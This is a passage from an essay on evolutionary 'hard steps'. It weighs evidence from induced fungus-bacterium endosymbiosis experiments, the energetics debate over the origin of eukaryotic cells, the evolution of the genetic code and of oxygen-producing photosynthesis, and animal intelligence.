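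The outcome depended on the species of bacteria. *E. coli* multiplied quickly and in clumps, and the fungus built internal walls around them. The rest of the fungus grew normally, and none of the spores it produced contained detectable bacteria. *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* naturally lives inside other strains of the same fungus, but the strain that received it does not normally host it and resists infection. These bacteria still spread through the fungus without triggering walls and got into a small share of its spores, so the next generation inherited them.

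At first, only 6.3 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63 per cent of those without. Giger and colleagues then used a machine to pick out the spores containing bacteria, which glowed, and only those went on to the next generation. After ten rounds of this selection, 75 per cent of spores with bacteria germinated, about the same as spores without. The share of all spores that both contained bacteria and could germinate rose from about 6 in a million to an average of 14 in a hundred.

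Most of this improvement came from the fungus. The researchers found nine common mutations across four lines of the fungus, and none in the bacteria. When they injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88 per cent of the resulting spores germinated, compared with 39 per cent for the original pair. Evolved spores also carried fewer bacteria, which seems to partly explain why they did better. Bacteria can also adapt to their hosts. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* describes later work with yeast in which *E. coli* acquired changes at particular genes that were associated with persisting inside the host.

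Without the sorting machine, the partnership did not last. Spores with bacteria fell below one in 100,000 within a single round in the original pair, and after four or five rounds in the evolved pair. Ten rounds of selection had made the partnership less of a burden on the fungus, but not a benefit. In fungal strains that naturally contain the bacterium, it makes a toxin that the fungus turns into a defence against amoebas and worms. The new pair also made the toxin, so it might have done better where predators were common, but the experiment did not include any.

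One obvious weakness of this experiment is that the guest, *M. rhizoxinica*, had already adapted to living in very similar hosts. A follow-up, *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism* (Gassler, Giger and colleagues, 2025), used *Ralstonia pickettii*, a mostly free-living bacterium from soil and water. It could not enter the fungus by itself, even alongside a species that could. Once injected, it doubled about every 1.7 hours, as fast as it does outside the fungus, and the fungus responded as if to a disease. In three separate injections, between 3 and 11 per cent of the spores containing bacteria germinated, compared with about 52 per cent of spores from the untouched strain.

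After 20 rounds of sorting in one line, about 42 per cent of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 67 per cent of those without. The fungus tolerated roughly twice as many bacteria and had turned down many of its defence genes, but its doubling time had risen from 98 minutes to about 112. Gassler and colleagues call this a shift towards commensalism, in which one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. That description is generous given the lower germination and slower growth, though the harm had clearly decreased.

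#### What a designer can and cannot arrange

These experiments show that a researcher can cause the rare event, even with a bacterium that could not enter the host cell unaided. If the difficulty of entry kept complex cells from evolving for two billion years, the merger was a chance-event step, and its rarity would not delay a designer.

But the injected pairs disappeared when the researchers left them alone, so the researchers also had to give the partnership a reason to continue. The sorting machine made carrying a bacterium essential, and the glycerol plates did the same for yeast. In nature, the surroundings would have had to do this. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the original guest may have been a parasite that used the ATP-swapping protein to steal energy from its host. If the pair then reached a place with oxygen, where the guest could make plenty of ATP and the host could make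 none, the flow would have reversed and only hosts with guests could have lived there. Reaching such a place would also have been partly luck, so the merger would still be more like an accident, a rare coincidence of partners and place.

The experiments are less informative about the original host because all of them used eukaryotes, which already had mitochondria, internal membranes and ways of distributing their contents when they divide or form spores. For example, *M. rhizoxinica* probably moved through the fungus along its internal skeleton, which may be how it reached the spores. An archaeon might have given a bacterium much less help, or had fewer defences against it. Nobody has yet reported putting a bacterium into an archaeon.

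The partnerships were also young. In the longest that Mehta and colleagues mention, a mutant bacterium had been stable inside yeast for more than 120 days. The ancestor of mitochondria had millions of years to lose most of its genes to the host and become an organelle, and none of the laboratory bacteria has gone that far. Putting a bacterium inside a host and then selecting for the pair was enough to make the bacterium heritable and less harmful within ten or twenty rounds, but turning one into a mitochondrion may have required much more.

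## Did complex cells also need a design that was hard to find?

For complex cells to arise, a bacterium had to start living stably inside another cell and then evolve into a mitochondrion. The rest of the eukaryotic cell had to evolve too. If the cell's parts were useful only in combination, the origin of complex cells was at least partly a complexity step, no matter how rare the merger was.

### The rest of the cell

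Eukaryotes keep their DNA in a nucleus, behind a membrane whose pores control what goes in and out. A skeleton of protein filaments gives the cell its shape, moves cargo and lets the cell wrap itself around food. Other membranes form compartments in which the cell makes, sorts and digests materials.

In prokaryotes, nearly every letter of a gene specifies part of a protein, but most eukaryotes have genes interrupted by introns, stretches that don't code for protein. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, then a large molecular machine called the spliceosome cuts out the introns and joins the remaining pieces. It can often join them in more than one way, so one gene can produce several proteins.

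Some of these parts depend on others. If ribosomes, which build proteins, reached the RNA before the spliceosome finished, they would translate the introns too. The nuclear membrane keeps the ribosomes away until the RNA is ready, which is one proposed reason the nucleus evolved.

The parts may still have evolved one at a time, as they did in the digital organisms that came to compare strings of digits. Lane lists bacteria with introns, straight chromosomes, internal membranes, nucleus-like structures, a moving skeleton or even other bacteria inside them, but no prokaryote has all of these. The spliceosome also seems to have evolved piece by piece. *Integrating Phylogenetics With Intron Positions Illuminates the Origin of the Complex Spliceosome* traces it to 102 ancestral components, most of which began as spare copies of genes with other jobs. But 33 of the 102 have no known relatives,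 so their origins are unknown.

Lane objects to a purely gradual account. Eyes evolved through small, useful changes, and they evolved many times. If the nucleus, the swallowing of food and sex had evolved the same way, prokaryotes should have evolved them repeatedly. Lane infers that some obstacle prevented this, and that the merger removed it.

### Did the merger lift a ceiling on complexity?

Lane and the biologist William Martin argued in 2010 that the obstacle was energy. By Lane's averages, single-celled eukaryotes use about a third as much power per gram as bacteria, but their cells are some 15,000 times heavier, so each cell uses nearly 5,000 times as much power. The largest bacterial genomes have about 10 million letters, while those of single-celled eukaryotes reach about 100 billion.

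Lane argues that a bacterium could not get the same benefit just by growing, because it makes its ATP at its own membranes and needs genes nearby to control the process. Giant bacteria therefore carry thousands of copies of their whole genome, whereas mitochondria keep only a small remnant of their genes. A large amoeba may contain 200,000 copies of a mitochondrial genome of about 30,000 letters, for a total of 6 billion letters. The same number of complete bacterial genomes, at 6 million letters each, would total 1.2 trillion.

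Lane calls the extra energy "permissive, not prescriptive", meaning it allowed larger genomes but did not cause them. The cause, in Lane's account, was DNA, including introns, that poured from the guest into the host's chromosomes. This raised the mutation rate, and cells that fused and pooled their genes could mask the damage, which led to the evolution of sex. Lane thinks all this happened quickly in a small, unstable population, which would explain why no intermediate forms survive. If so, the merger was the bottleneck and the rest followed by ordinary evolution, which would make the whole transition a chance-event step.

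Lane also points to at least 1,000 species of simple single-celled eukaryotes without ordinary mitochondria. All of them descend from ancestors that had mitochondria, and none evolved directly from prokaryotes. If both routes were equally likely, the odds against this pattern would be about a million to one, even if mitochondria were lost independently only 20 times. But equal odds are unrealistic, because losing a mitochondrion is easier than evolving a nucleus. The comparison shows that prokaryotes rarely, if ever, evolved into complex cells, but not that a lack of energy stopped them.

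Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, reject the energy argument. They found that the ATP needed to build a cell rises almost in proportion to its volume, and that bacteria and eukaryotes follow the same trend, with no jump where mitochondria appear. They also doubt that bacteria run out of membrane space for making ATP. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, covers only about 1 per cent of the bacterial cell membrane, and the rest of the respiratory machinery covers about 5.5 per cent. Mitochondrial membranes also take energy to build. In a small eukaryotic cell, making their lipids takes around 5 per cent of the energy used for growth, or 15 per cent if we include the energy the cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials.

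The dispute has since turned to the data. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, a reply from the other camp, checked 80 of the 246 values that Lynch and Marinov took from the literature and found that more than half differed from the cited source or did not appear in it.

Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, disputes Lynch and Marinov's estimate of the ATP needed to make amino acids. Their average of 23.5 ATP per amino acid includes the energy the cell would have gained by burning the ingredients instead. *E. coli* growing on glucose directly uses about 0.28 ATP per amino acid. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, adds up estimates like Lynch and Marinov's for a whole *E. coli* cell and gets 44 billion ATP per division, but measurements of growing cells imply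 a supply of about 10 billion.

Martin is right that a cell cannot both burn its ingredients and build with them, so these energy figures do not add up to an energy budget. But this does not save the energy argument, because two of Lynch and Marinov's results do not depend on how much energy is assigned to an amino acid. They derived the line relating a cell's energy use to its volume from how fast growing cells use up food, and the membrane coverage from counts of protein molecules.

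Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022), in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes*, take a position in between. They point out that in Lynch and Marinov's data, the number of ATP synthases rises faster than cell surface area, so a cell with 100 times the surface has about 330 times as many. If yeast or human cells had to fit all their respiratory machinery into the outer membrane, the machinery would cover more than a third of the membrane. Mitochondria may therefore be essential for large cells but not for small ones, and the first eukaryotes could have been small.

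Other evidence suggests that complexity does not always require mitochondrial power. *Breath-giving cooperation* notes that some eukaryotes without mitochondria have barely more genes than large prokaryotes but can still swallow their food. However, these cells inherited their machinery from ancestors that had mitochondria, so they do not show that it could have evolved without mitochondria.

The size of the early benefit is also uncertain. Martin calculates that the first guests could have doubled the host's supply of ATP if the host made its own food from carbon dioxide and acquired genes from the guest for living on amino acids. In that case, the benefit would have depended on gene transfer as well as the merger.

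Martin (2026) has another argument for the link between merger and complexity. Roughly 10^40 prokaryotic cells have ever lived, and only one of them became the ancestor of mitochondria and one its host. Martin concludes that the merger and the origin of eukaryotes were the same event and that one caused the other. The figure doesn't measure how improbable that event was, because any group with a single common ancestor traces back to one cell among all those that ever lived, however easily the group could have arisen. The huge number of cells does show that mutation and selection did not routinely turn prokaryotes into eukaryotes, but either a rare accident or a difficult design could explain that.

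The energy argument therefore plausibly explains why cells with mitochondria could later become so large, but it does not rule out other causes of delay in the origin of eukaryotes.

### Did proteins become too long to find?

In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro and colleagues argue that the obstacle to complex cells was the search for new proteins. They compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species, most of them bacteria. Three letters of a gene specify one amino acid, so a prokaryotic protein has about a third as many amino acids as its gene has letters. This pattern holds up to an average gene length of about 1,500 letters. Beyond that, average protein length stays at around 500 amino acids, while genes keep growing by adding non-coding sequence. The average human gene is about 68,000 letters long.

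Muro and colleagues interpret this as an easy-hard-easy pattern, known from computer science. Some search problems are quick to solve when small and take longer as they grow, until another kind of solution becomes available and the time needed falls again. They argue that evolution found short proteins easily, but that longer ones became practically impossible to find. In their account, non-coding sequence solved this problem because splicing and new forms of gene control let evolution make new combinations without longer proteins.

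To measure the difficulty, they took the time between the last universal common ancestor of all life, about 3.6 billion years ago, and each group's split from the human lineage. They divided this by the group's average gene length. The result peaks at a gene length of about 1,500 letters, which they interpret as the point where the search was hardest.

The peak is much weaker evidence than it looks. Their model assumes that average gene length grows exponentially, starting from about 554 letters. Those assumptions are enough to produce a peak:

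| Million years after the common ancestor | Average gene length in the model (letters) | Years per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 710 | 350,000 |
| 500 | 920 | 540,000 |
| 990 | 1,500 | 660,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,200 | 480,000 |
| 3,600 | 21,000 | 170,000 |

Anything that grows exponentially behaves this way. The age of a savings account divided by its balance also rises and then falls, peaking when the balance reaches *e* (about 2.72) times the first deposit. That peak doesn't mean money was hardest to find then. For genes, the peak comes at 2.72 times the starting length of 554, or about 1,500. This matches the length at which proteins stop growing, which is interesting, but it is a single match, and the starting length is itself an estimate from the genes of living species.

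Another problem with the growth law is that genes cannot lengthen steadily in every lineage. Living bacteria have been evolving for as long as living mammals, yet their genes have stayed short. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct history from modern species and that their model leaves out the splitting of species. They also mention a simpler explanation for the constant protein length. Long proteins take more energy to make and fold slowly, so they may be less useful rather than harder to find.

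The threshold does not quite separate prokaryotes from eukaryotes either, because many single-celled fungi, which are eukaryotes, have genes with almost no non-coding sequence.

Even if the model were right, it would not make the origin of eukaryotes a hard step, because average gene length would reach the threshold about a billion years after the common ancestor, well within the time the Earth stays habitable. The model would then need an explanation for why so few lineages crossed the threshold. The study is good evidence that prokaryotes and eukaryotes build their genes differently, but it provides little evidence about how improbable the change was.

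### Which parts came first?

Gene duplications give more direct evidence about the order of events. After a gene duplicates, the two copies gradually become different, and the amount of difference gives a rough date for the duplication. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025), Kay, Spang and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria, using fossils to tie the dates to the geological record. All of these duplications happened before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes.

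| Event | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Host lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Genes for actin, a skeleton protein, begin to duplicate | About 2.8 |
| Enzyme that copies genes into RNA splits into specialised versions | Before 2.4 |
| Genes for digestive compartments begin to duplicate | About 2.4 |
| Merger with the ancestor of mitochondria is under way | About 2.2 |
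| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

According to these dates, 85 per cent of the archaeal duplications came before the merger. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had a developed skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus. They reject theories in which the mitochondrion came first.

That rejection is too confident. The method dates gene duplications, but a new copy may have taken on its modern role much later. Many of the date ranges are also wide. One actin relative that cells need to swallow particles dates to between 2.72 and 2.06 billion years ago, so it could have appeared before or after the merger. The method also cannot reliably date genes that exist only in eukaryotes, including those for many components of the nuclear pores. The critique *Eukaryogenesis* accepts that the proposed order may be right but calls it premature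 to discard the alternatives based on one type of analysis.

Two studies from 2026 used the ancestry of genes instead. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, tested which prokaryotes carry the closest relatives of each widespread eukaryotic gene family. In the 4,290 groups of related genes with a reasonably clear answer, Asgard archaea received about half of the total statistical support. They contributed genes for copying DNA, making and sorting proteins, and moving material in and out of the nucleus, among others. Alphaproteobacteria mostly contributed genes for producing energy and making iron-sulphur clusters, small chemical units that many enzymes need.

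Tobiasson and colleagues infer that the main features of the complex cell evolved in the archaeal lineage before it captured the bacterium. Their results fit that order but do not establish it, because a gene's ancestry shows only where the gene came from. An archaeal gene could have acquired its new function after the merger.

In *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) find evidence that the genes came from more sources. They estimate that the last common ancestor of complex cells had about 7,800 to 12,900 protein families. They confidently traced about 4 per cent of these to alphaproteobacteria, 3.3 per cent to Asgard archaea, and 3.9 and 2.2 per cent to the bacterial groups Myxococcota and Planctomycetota, respectively. A further 4.5 per cent seem to have come through viruses, mostly giant ones.

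Bernabeu and colleagues report a far smaller Asgard share than Tobiasson and colleagues' half, mainly because they count only the most secure cases and include protein families with no clear origin in the total.

Bernabeu and colleagues estimated the order of the transfers from how much each gene had changed since it split from its closest prokaryotic relatives. The Asgard genes came first, then those from Planctomycetota. The genes from Myxococcota and the ancestor of mitochondria arrived later, at about the same time as each other. They argue that eukaryotes emerged through a series of partnerships, perhaps in microbial mats, where many species live in close contact. They cannot tell whether any of the additional bacteria lived inside the host. IRB Barcelona, where the team works, says the findings do not contradict the central role of the mitochondrion.

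Kay and colleagues found that 16 of 19 duplications of genes from other bacteria came after the merger, and they take this as evidence against theories in which the host had earlier bacterial symbionts. The two results are compatible if the host acquired some of these genes early but duplicated them only later.

### Accident or design?

If the mitochondrion came before the other features of complex cells, placing a bacterium inside a simple archaeon could have set off the rest. If it came late, doing so 3 billion years ago would probably have had little effect, because the host was not ready. A host that could already take in particles would also have had many more chances to acquire a bacterium, so the merger would have depended less on luck.

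A late mitochondrion does not make the origin of eukaryotes a complexity step, though. In Kay and colleagues' account, the host gained its skeleton and compartments over more than half a billion years, largely by copying and modifying genes it already had. This looks more like the evolution of the eye than a set of parts that had to appear together. Nobody has shown that every stage was useful, and some may have been slow enough to count as hard steps. But the new features must have lasted for long periods, which they could not have done if they had worked only once all of them were present.

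Living Asgard archaea have had as long as our own ancestors to develop their versions of eukaryotic parts, yet the ones biologists have grown are still small and simple. So having the parts did not reliably lead to a complex cell, either because these lineages never acquired the right partner or because turning the parts into a eukaryote was itself difficult.

The later history of eukaryotes makes the partnership a better candidate for the hard step than the host's design. Cells with every eukaryotic feature have long been swallowing bacteria, yet biologists know of only three cases, besides mitochondria, in which a captured bacterium became an organelle. Biologists reported the most recently discovered case, a nitrogen-fixing organelle in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, in 2024. So even the complete host design seems not to have been enough. The merger also happened close in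 time to the first lasting rise in oxygen, which Kay and colleagues date to between 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago, so conditions on Earth may have caused part of the delay.

The origin of complex cells was probably more of a chance-event step than a complexity step. The host's evolution looks long but mostly gradual, and the part that most clearly looks rare is the formation of a lasting partnership between two cells. The case for a hard-to-find design is strongest for the features whose origins nobody can yet trace. About a third of the protein families in the last common ancestor of eukaryotes have no recognisable relatives outside the group, and fitting two cells' genes and membranes together may have needed several changes at once. If even a few of those changes were useless on their own, design would account for much more of the difficulty.

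## Were the genetic code and oxygen-producing photosynthesis hard design problems?

The genetic code is a better candidate for a complexity step than the eukaryotic cell, because no single event like a merger could have started it. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis also needed several matched parts, but bacteria already had some of them.

### How a cell reads its genes

A cell reads messenger RNA, the RNA copy of a gene, in groups of three letters called codons. RNA has four letters, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, and the genetic code assigns each one to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal. *The Role of Mutations, Addition of Amino Acids* notes that nearly all living things share the same assignments.

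Small adaptor molecules called transfer RNAs match amino acids to codons. One end of each has three letters that pair with a codon, and the other end carries an amino acid. The ribosome lines the adaptors up along the messenger and joins their amino acids into a chain. Enzymes called aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, or loading enzymes, attach the amino acids to the adaptors and so determine what each codon means. *Initial Amino Acid:Codon Assignments and Strength of Codon:Anticodon Binding* describes the loading enzymes as writing the code and the ribosome as reading it.

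The loading enzymes are themselves proteins, so a cell can make them only with adaptors that are already loaded. *Three Biopolymers and Origin of Life Scenarios* calls this a "chicken and egg conundrum". A cell that lost all its loading enzymes could not replace them, even though it still had the genes for them.

### The algorithmic bottleneck

Prokopenko and colleagues call a transition an algorithmic bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

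1. Symbolic encoding: symbols stand for functions, as codons stand for amino acids.
2. An interpreter: some machinery turns the symbols into what they stand for.
3. Closure of the loop: the encoded information helps to specify or maintain the interpreter.

They express the third condition with two equations. Reading the encoded description *C* produces the interpreter *I*, so *I* = *f*(*C*). The interpreter helps build an organism that preserves and copies the description, so *C* = *g*(*I*). A lasting code has to satisfy both equations, which means that *C* = *g*(*f*(*C*)). The genes therefore have to specify machinery that reads them well enough for cells carrying those genes to persist.

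By this definition, a transition can be very difficult without being an algorithmic bottleneck. The merger that produced complex cells was not one, for example, because the two cells already shared a genetic code. Prokopenko and colleagues think that the origins of the genetic code and human language were algorithmic bottlenecks.

They explain why such a loop is hard to establish by describing early life as two games. In the codon-signalling game, some molecules carry a sequence and others translate it. Both do well if translation yields plenty of working protein, and badly if it is slow or inserts the wrong amino acids. There are so many possible codes that different groups may settle on incompatible ones. In the metabolic game, primitive cells make useful substances that leak out to their neighbours. Cells that contribute nothing still benefit, so cooperation survives only if contributors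 cluster together or can keep what they make.

Each game affects the other. A more reliable code helps cells control their membranes and suppress freeloaders, and successful cooperation favours groups that share a code. But a failure in one can also cause the other to fail.

Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that these coupled games have a saddle-type equilibrium, which is like a mountain pass. The slopes on either side lead down to the pass, but a small step forwards or backwards from there leads down into a valley. Early life could similarly have come close to a working code and then lost it through a few translation errors or the spread of freeloaders. On this view, only a narrow set of paths leads to a stable code.

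The circular dependence is well established, but the narrow path is a conjecture. The paper does not simulate the coupled games or estimate how often they would succeed. Its stated aim is to diagnose why the transition is difficult, but a hard step is defined by its waiting time, and the proposal gives no rate for calculating that time.

A saddle does not by itself make success rare. For example, suppose that translation machinery slows a primitive cell's growth by 2 units, but also adds 10 units multiplied by the share of its neighbours that use the same code. The machinery gives a net benefit only if more than a fifth of the neighbours share the code, which in a group of ten cells takes three users.

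If one cell in a thousand has a crude version of the code, about one group in 8 million will contain three or more users, so about 120,000 of a trillion such groups would reach the threshold. If only one cell in a million has it, the chance that any of the trillion groups reaches the threshold is about 1 in 8,000. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the difficulty depends on numbers nobody has measured. Prokopenko and colleagues make a related point about cooperation among early humans, where the likely outcome depends on how many starting points lead to each stable state.

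### Can a step be rare and still early?

The genetic code must be older than the last common ancestor of all living things, because that ancestor had it. According to Mills and colleagues, the Earth became habitable between about 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago, and the oldest possible chemical traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old. That leaves between 200 and 800 million years for life to begin.

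An early date is compatible with one hard step. If there were five hard steps in a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that the first would happen within 400 million years is 1 − (1 − 0.4/5.5)⁵, or about 31 per cent. The chance that at least two would happen is only about 4.5 per cent within 400 million years and about 16 per cent within 800 million. If the first self-copying molecules were already a hard step, the code is therefore less likely to have been another. Watson similarly argues that a cluster of very early transitions could hardly include more than one hard step.

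Prokopenko and colleagues reply that the code may have had to arise early or not at all. Life based on RNA might have become quite complex without proteins, and then depended so heavily on its RNA machinery that it could no longer switch to using them. In that case, the code would have arisen on few planets, but early on those.

This makes the genetic code something like a try-once step, so its improbability doesn't change the timing of the later steps. The reply is consistent, but it means the code's early date is no evidence for the proposal, since we should see an early code whether codes arise easily or arise rarely and only early. To choose between these two possibilities, we would need evidence that RNA-based life loses its chance to evolve translation.

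All life shares one code, but this is also only weak evidence that codes are hard to evolve, because several codes could have arisen and then converged on one. Prokopenko and colleagues describe a period when primitive cells exchanged genes freely, which works best between cells with compatible codes. Mills and colleagues mention an estimate that life could have started at least ten times with only one lineage surviving.

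### A code that grew

The main alternative is that the code began in a small, imprecise form and improved gradually. *Three Biopolymers and Origin of Life Scenarios* suggests that some early adaptors may have loaded themselves with amino acids, without enzymes. *Initial Amino Acid:Codon Assignments* offers some chemical support, reporting that the last three letters of an RNA resembling the loading end of an adaptor influence which amino acid attaches to it. But in modern adaptors, the loading end is about 7.5 nanometres from the letters that pair with the codon. Self-loading might therefore explain how an adaptor came to prefer an amino acid, but not how that amino acid became linked to a particular codon.

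Once any translation existed, the circular dependence could have helped. A crude loading enzyme that confused similar amino acids would have produced a mixture of slightly different proteins. If some of them could do the same crude loading, translation could continue, and any improvement in accuracy would have produced better loading enzymes, which would have improved accuracy further. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory evidence that fits this account. Cut-down versions of one class of loading enzyme work better when alanine, a simpler amino acid, replaces two that probably joined the code late.

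Douglas and colleagues also looked for traces of a smaller code in living proteins. Several pairs of loading enzymes, such as those for tryptophan and tyrosine, are each other's closest relatives. The ancestor of such a pair may have loaded either both amino acids without distinguishing them or only one. In either case, the code would have had one fewer distinct amino acid before the pair split. The usual models of protein evolution assume 20 amino acids throughout, so the researchers built one with 19 before a certain date and 20 after it.

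Tests on proteins that arose only in eukaryotes strongly rejected the new model, as expected, because the code was complete long before those proteins existed. Tests on proteins older than the last common ancestor of all life generally supported it. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the splitting of loading enzymes explains much of the code's evolution, although other, unknown factors also contributed. They think a two-stage model is probably still too simple.

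Some living bacteria and archaea have no enzyme for loading asparagine or glutamine. They attach a different amino acid to the adaptor and then convert it to the right one, so a code can work with an incomplete set of loading enzymes. Lei, de Farias and Burton (2026), in *The Evolution of the First Code*, infer that chemistry of this kind brought asparagine, glutamine and cysteine into the code. They also argue that the code needed chemical changes to the adaptors, so the enzymes that made those changes must have been among the first proteins. On their account, the adaptors, loading enzymes, ribosomes and code evolved together.

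This is good evidence that the code did not appear all at once with 20 amino acids. It is much weaker evidence about the first closed loop, because a code with only a few amino acids still needs something to read it. Prokopenko and colleagues accept that a long period of gradual change probably came before the threshold, so the two accounts disagree mainly about how hard it was to reach the smallest working loop. The code is still the strongest candidate for a complexity step, but that loop may have been far simpler than the modern machinery.

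### Splitting water

Photosynthesis uses light to move electrons to carbon dioxide, which the cell builds into living matter. The older kind takes electrons from hydrogen, sulphide or dissolved iron and releases no oxygen. The newer kind takes them from water, which is far more plentiful, and releases oxygen as waste.

The ability to capture light seems to have evolved relatively easily. Bains and Schulze-Makuch count between two and four origins: the chlorophyll and retinal systems, plus pigments in some fungi and an aphid that may also turn light into usable energy. *Photosynthesis Has Been Established Only Once* (Imhoff and Kyndt, 2026) compares 141 protein sequences and traces all chlorophyll-based photosynthesis to a single ancestor. It does not consider retinal systems, so its title does not contradict the larger count.

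Splitting water, by contrast, evolved only once as far as anyone knows, in the ancestors of cyanobacteria. Chlorophyll-based photosynthesis uses protein complexes called reaction centres, which come in two types. Other photosynthetic bacteria have only one type, but cyanobacteria, and the plastids descended from them in plants and algae, use both together. This gives them enough energy to take electrons from water and use them to make living matter.

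Producing oxygen takes more than having both types of reaction centre. The machinery has to remove four electrons from two water molecules to make one oxygen molecule. *Structure Function Studies of Photosystem II Using X-Ray Free Electron Lasers* explains that a cluster of four manganese atoms, one calcium atom and five oxygen atoms does this by storing up four oxidising steps. Bains and Schulze-Makuch add that the reaction centres had to shift further apart in electrical potential, and that oxygen-sensitive parts had to become resistant to oxygen.

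If each of these changes was useful by itself, selection could have built the system gradually. The evidence is mixed. Imhoff and Kyndt find that early reaction centres had two identical halves, and that several lineages independently duplicated the gene and evolved different halves, so this refinement was not rare. But *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* reports no evidence of an intermediate organism that used both types of reaction centre without splitting water.

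Some biologists propose that early cells took electrons from hydrogen peroxide or dissolved manganese as an intermediate stage before taking them from water. Peroxide is the less promising candidate. According to *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth*, half of any peroxide disappears within 0.7 seconds in water containing dissolved iron, which was abundant on the early Earth.

#### Difficult, or just first?

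Cyanobacteria might also have pre-empted any rivals. As support, Bains and Schulze-Makuch note that cyanobacteria capture carbon dioxide poorly. Their pathway is the least efficient of the six known, and its main enzyme is slow and sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Such a flawed system may have succeeded because it was first. Bains and Schulze-Makuch call this a weak argument and leave open that splitting water was improbable. The inefficiency is also in capturing carbon, so it is weak evidence about how hard it was to split water. Burnetti and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because their model covers the energy that organisms get from light but not the source of their electrons.

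Pre-emption can explain why there was no second origin, but not how long the first one took. That wait would be better evidence of difficulty, but the dates are so uncertain that it could have been a billion years or almost nothing. Imhoff and Kyndt date the first photosynthetic life to more than 3.2 to 3.5 billion years ago. *Structure Function Studies of Photosystem II* puts the first splitting of water at roughly 2.5 to 3 billion years ago, but Bains and Schulze-Makuch cite indirect signs that it began as early as 3.5 billion years ago.

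Conditions on the early Earth may have caused part of any delay in the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us* argues that bacteria could easily get hydrogen and iron to use instead of water, and that a shortage of phosphorus and usable nitrogen would have limited the growth even of those that could use water. Mills and colleagues mention evidence that the early oceans were hotter than 70°C, about the highest temperature at which modern cyanobacteria grow, although the oceans are cooler in many climate models.

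Watson considers splitting water a good candidate for a hard step because it needed two coupled photosystems and a unique catalyst. If that is right, most planets with microbes will never develop an oxygen-rich atmosphere, which astronomers may be able to check by studying planets around other stars. If splitting water was a hard step, it was probably closer to an intrinsic-complexity step than to a chance event, because the catalyst would still have had to evolve once both photosystems were in one cell. But the case for it being hard is weaker than the case for the genetic code, because useful intermediates are easier to imagine and most of the machinery already existed.

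### Many-celled bodies

Multicellularity is an example of an easier transition. Burnetti and colleagues note that it has evolved dozens of times. Complex bodies with specialised cells are rarer, but Mills and colleagues count at least four living groups besides animals that have them, including land plants and mushroom-forming fungi. Watson therefore rules out complex multicellularity as a hard step.

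One likely reason is that the early stages of multicellularity can be useful. Cells that stay attached after dividing form a group, which may benefit from its size before any of its cells specialise. By contrast, a water-splitting cluster that could complete only three of the four oxidising steps would release no oxygen.

Laboratory experiments with "snowflake" yeast, whose cells stay attached in clusters, suggest that conditions can still hold back later stages. In one experiment that Mills and colleagues describe, researchers let clusters evolve with no oxygen, 27 per cent of today's level, or 72 per cent. The clusters became much larger with no oxygen and at 72 per cent, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen may therefore have held back large bodies more than none at all. This may not apply to the ancestors of animals, which probably had whip-like structures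 that could stir water past their cells, whereas yeast relies on oxygen seeping in.

Some biologists still regard animals as a special case. Watson reports an argument that their multicellularity was particularly difficult to evolve, partly because animals have far more types of cell than plants or algae do. Animal cells can also swallow other cells, which plants and fungi cannot do because of their cell walls. But almost any group is unique if described narrowly enough. To show that animals passed a hard step, biologists would need evidence that combining cell-swallowing with a complex body was improbable, and that observers could not have evolved without that combination.

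## Was human intelligence an accident, a hard design or neither?

Mills and colleagues surveyed eight lists of hard steps. All eight include *Homo sapiens*, but only one has a separate entry for animal intelligence. A single entry for human intelligence combines at least three transitions: the origin of nervous systems, the evolution of animals that learn flexibly and use tools, and the emergence of human-level thought and language. Each may have been a different kind of step.

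### Clever animals on separate branches

Octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors. Shulman and Bostrom give estimates of when the ancestors of these animals separated from ours:

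| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor already had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | A very simple nervous system in a tiny, wormlike body |
| Crow | About 300 million years ago | A vertebrate brain, but no neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain) |
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | A mammal's brain, including a neocortex |

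The octopus is the most informative case because little of its intelligence can have come from an ancestor it shares with us. Elephants and humans inherited the same basic brain from an early mammal, so elephants are evidence only about the last 100 million years of evolution.

The selection effect does not undermine this evidence, because it guarantees success only among our own ancestors. Suppose thirty other lineages could have evolved a crow's level of cognition. If each had a one in ten chance, the probability that at least one succeeded is 96 per cent. If each had a one in a million chance, the probability is 0.003 per cent, and our own existence does not raise it.

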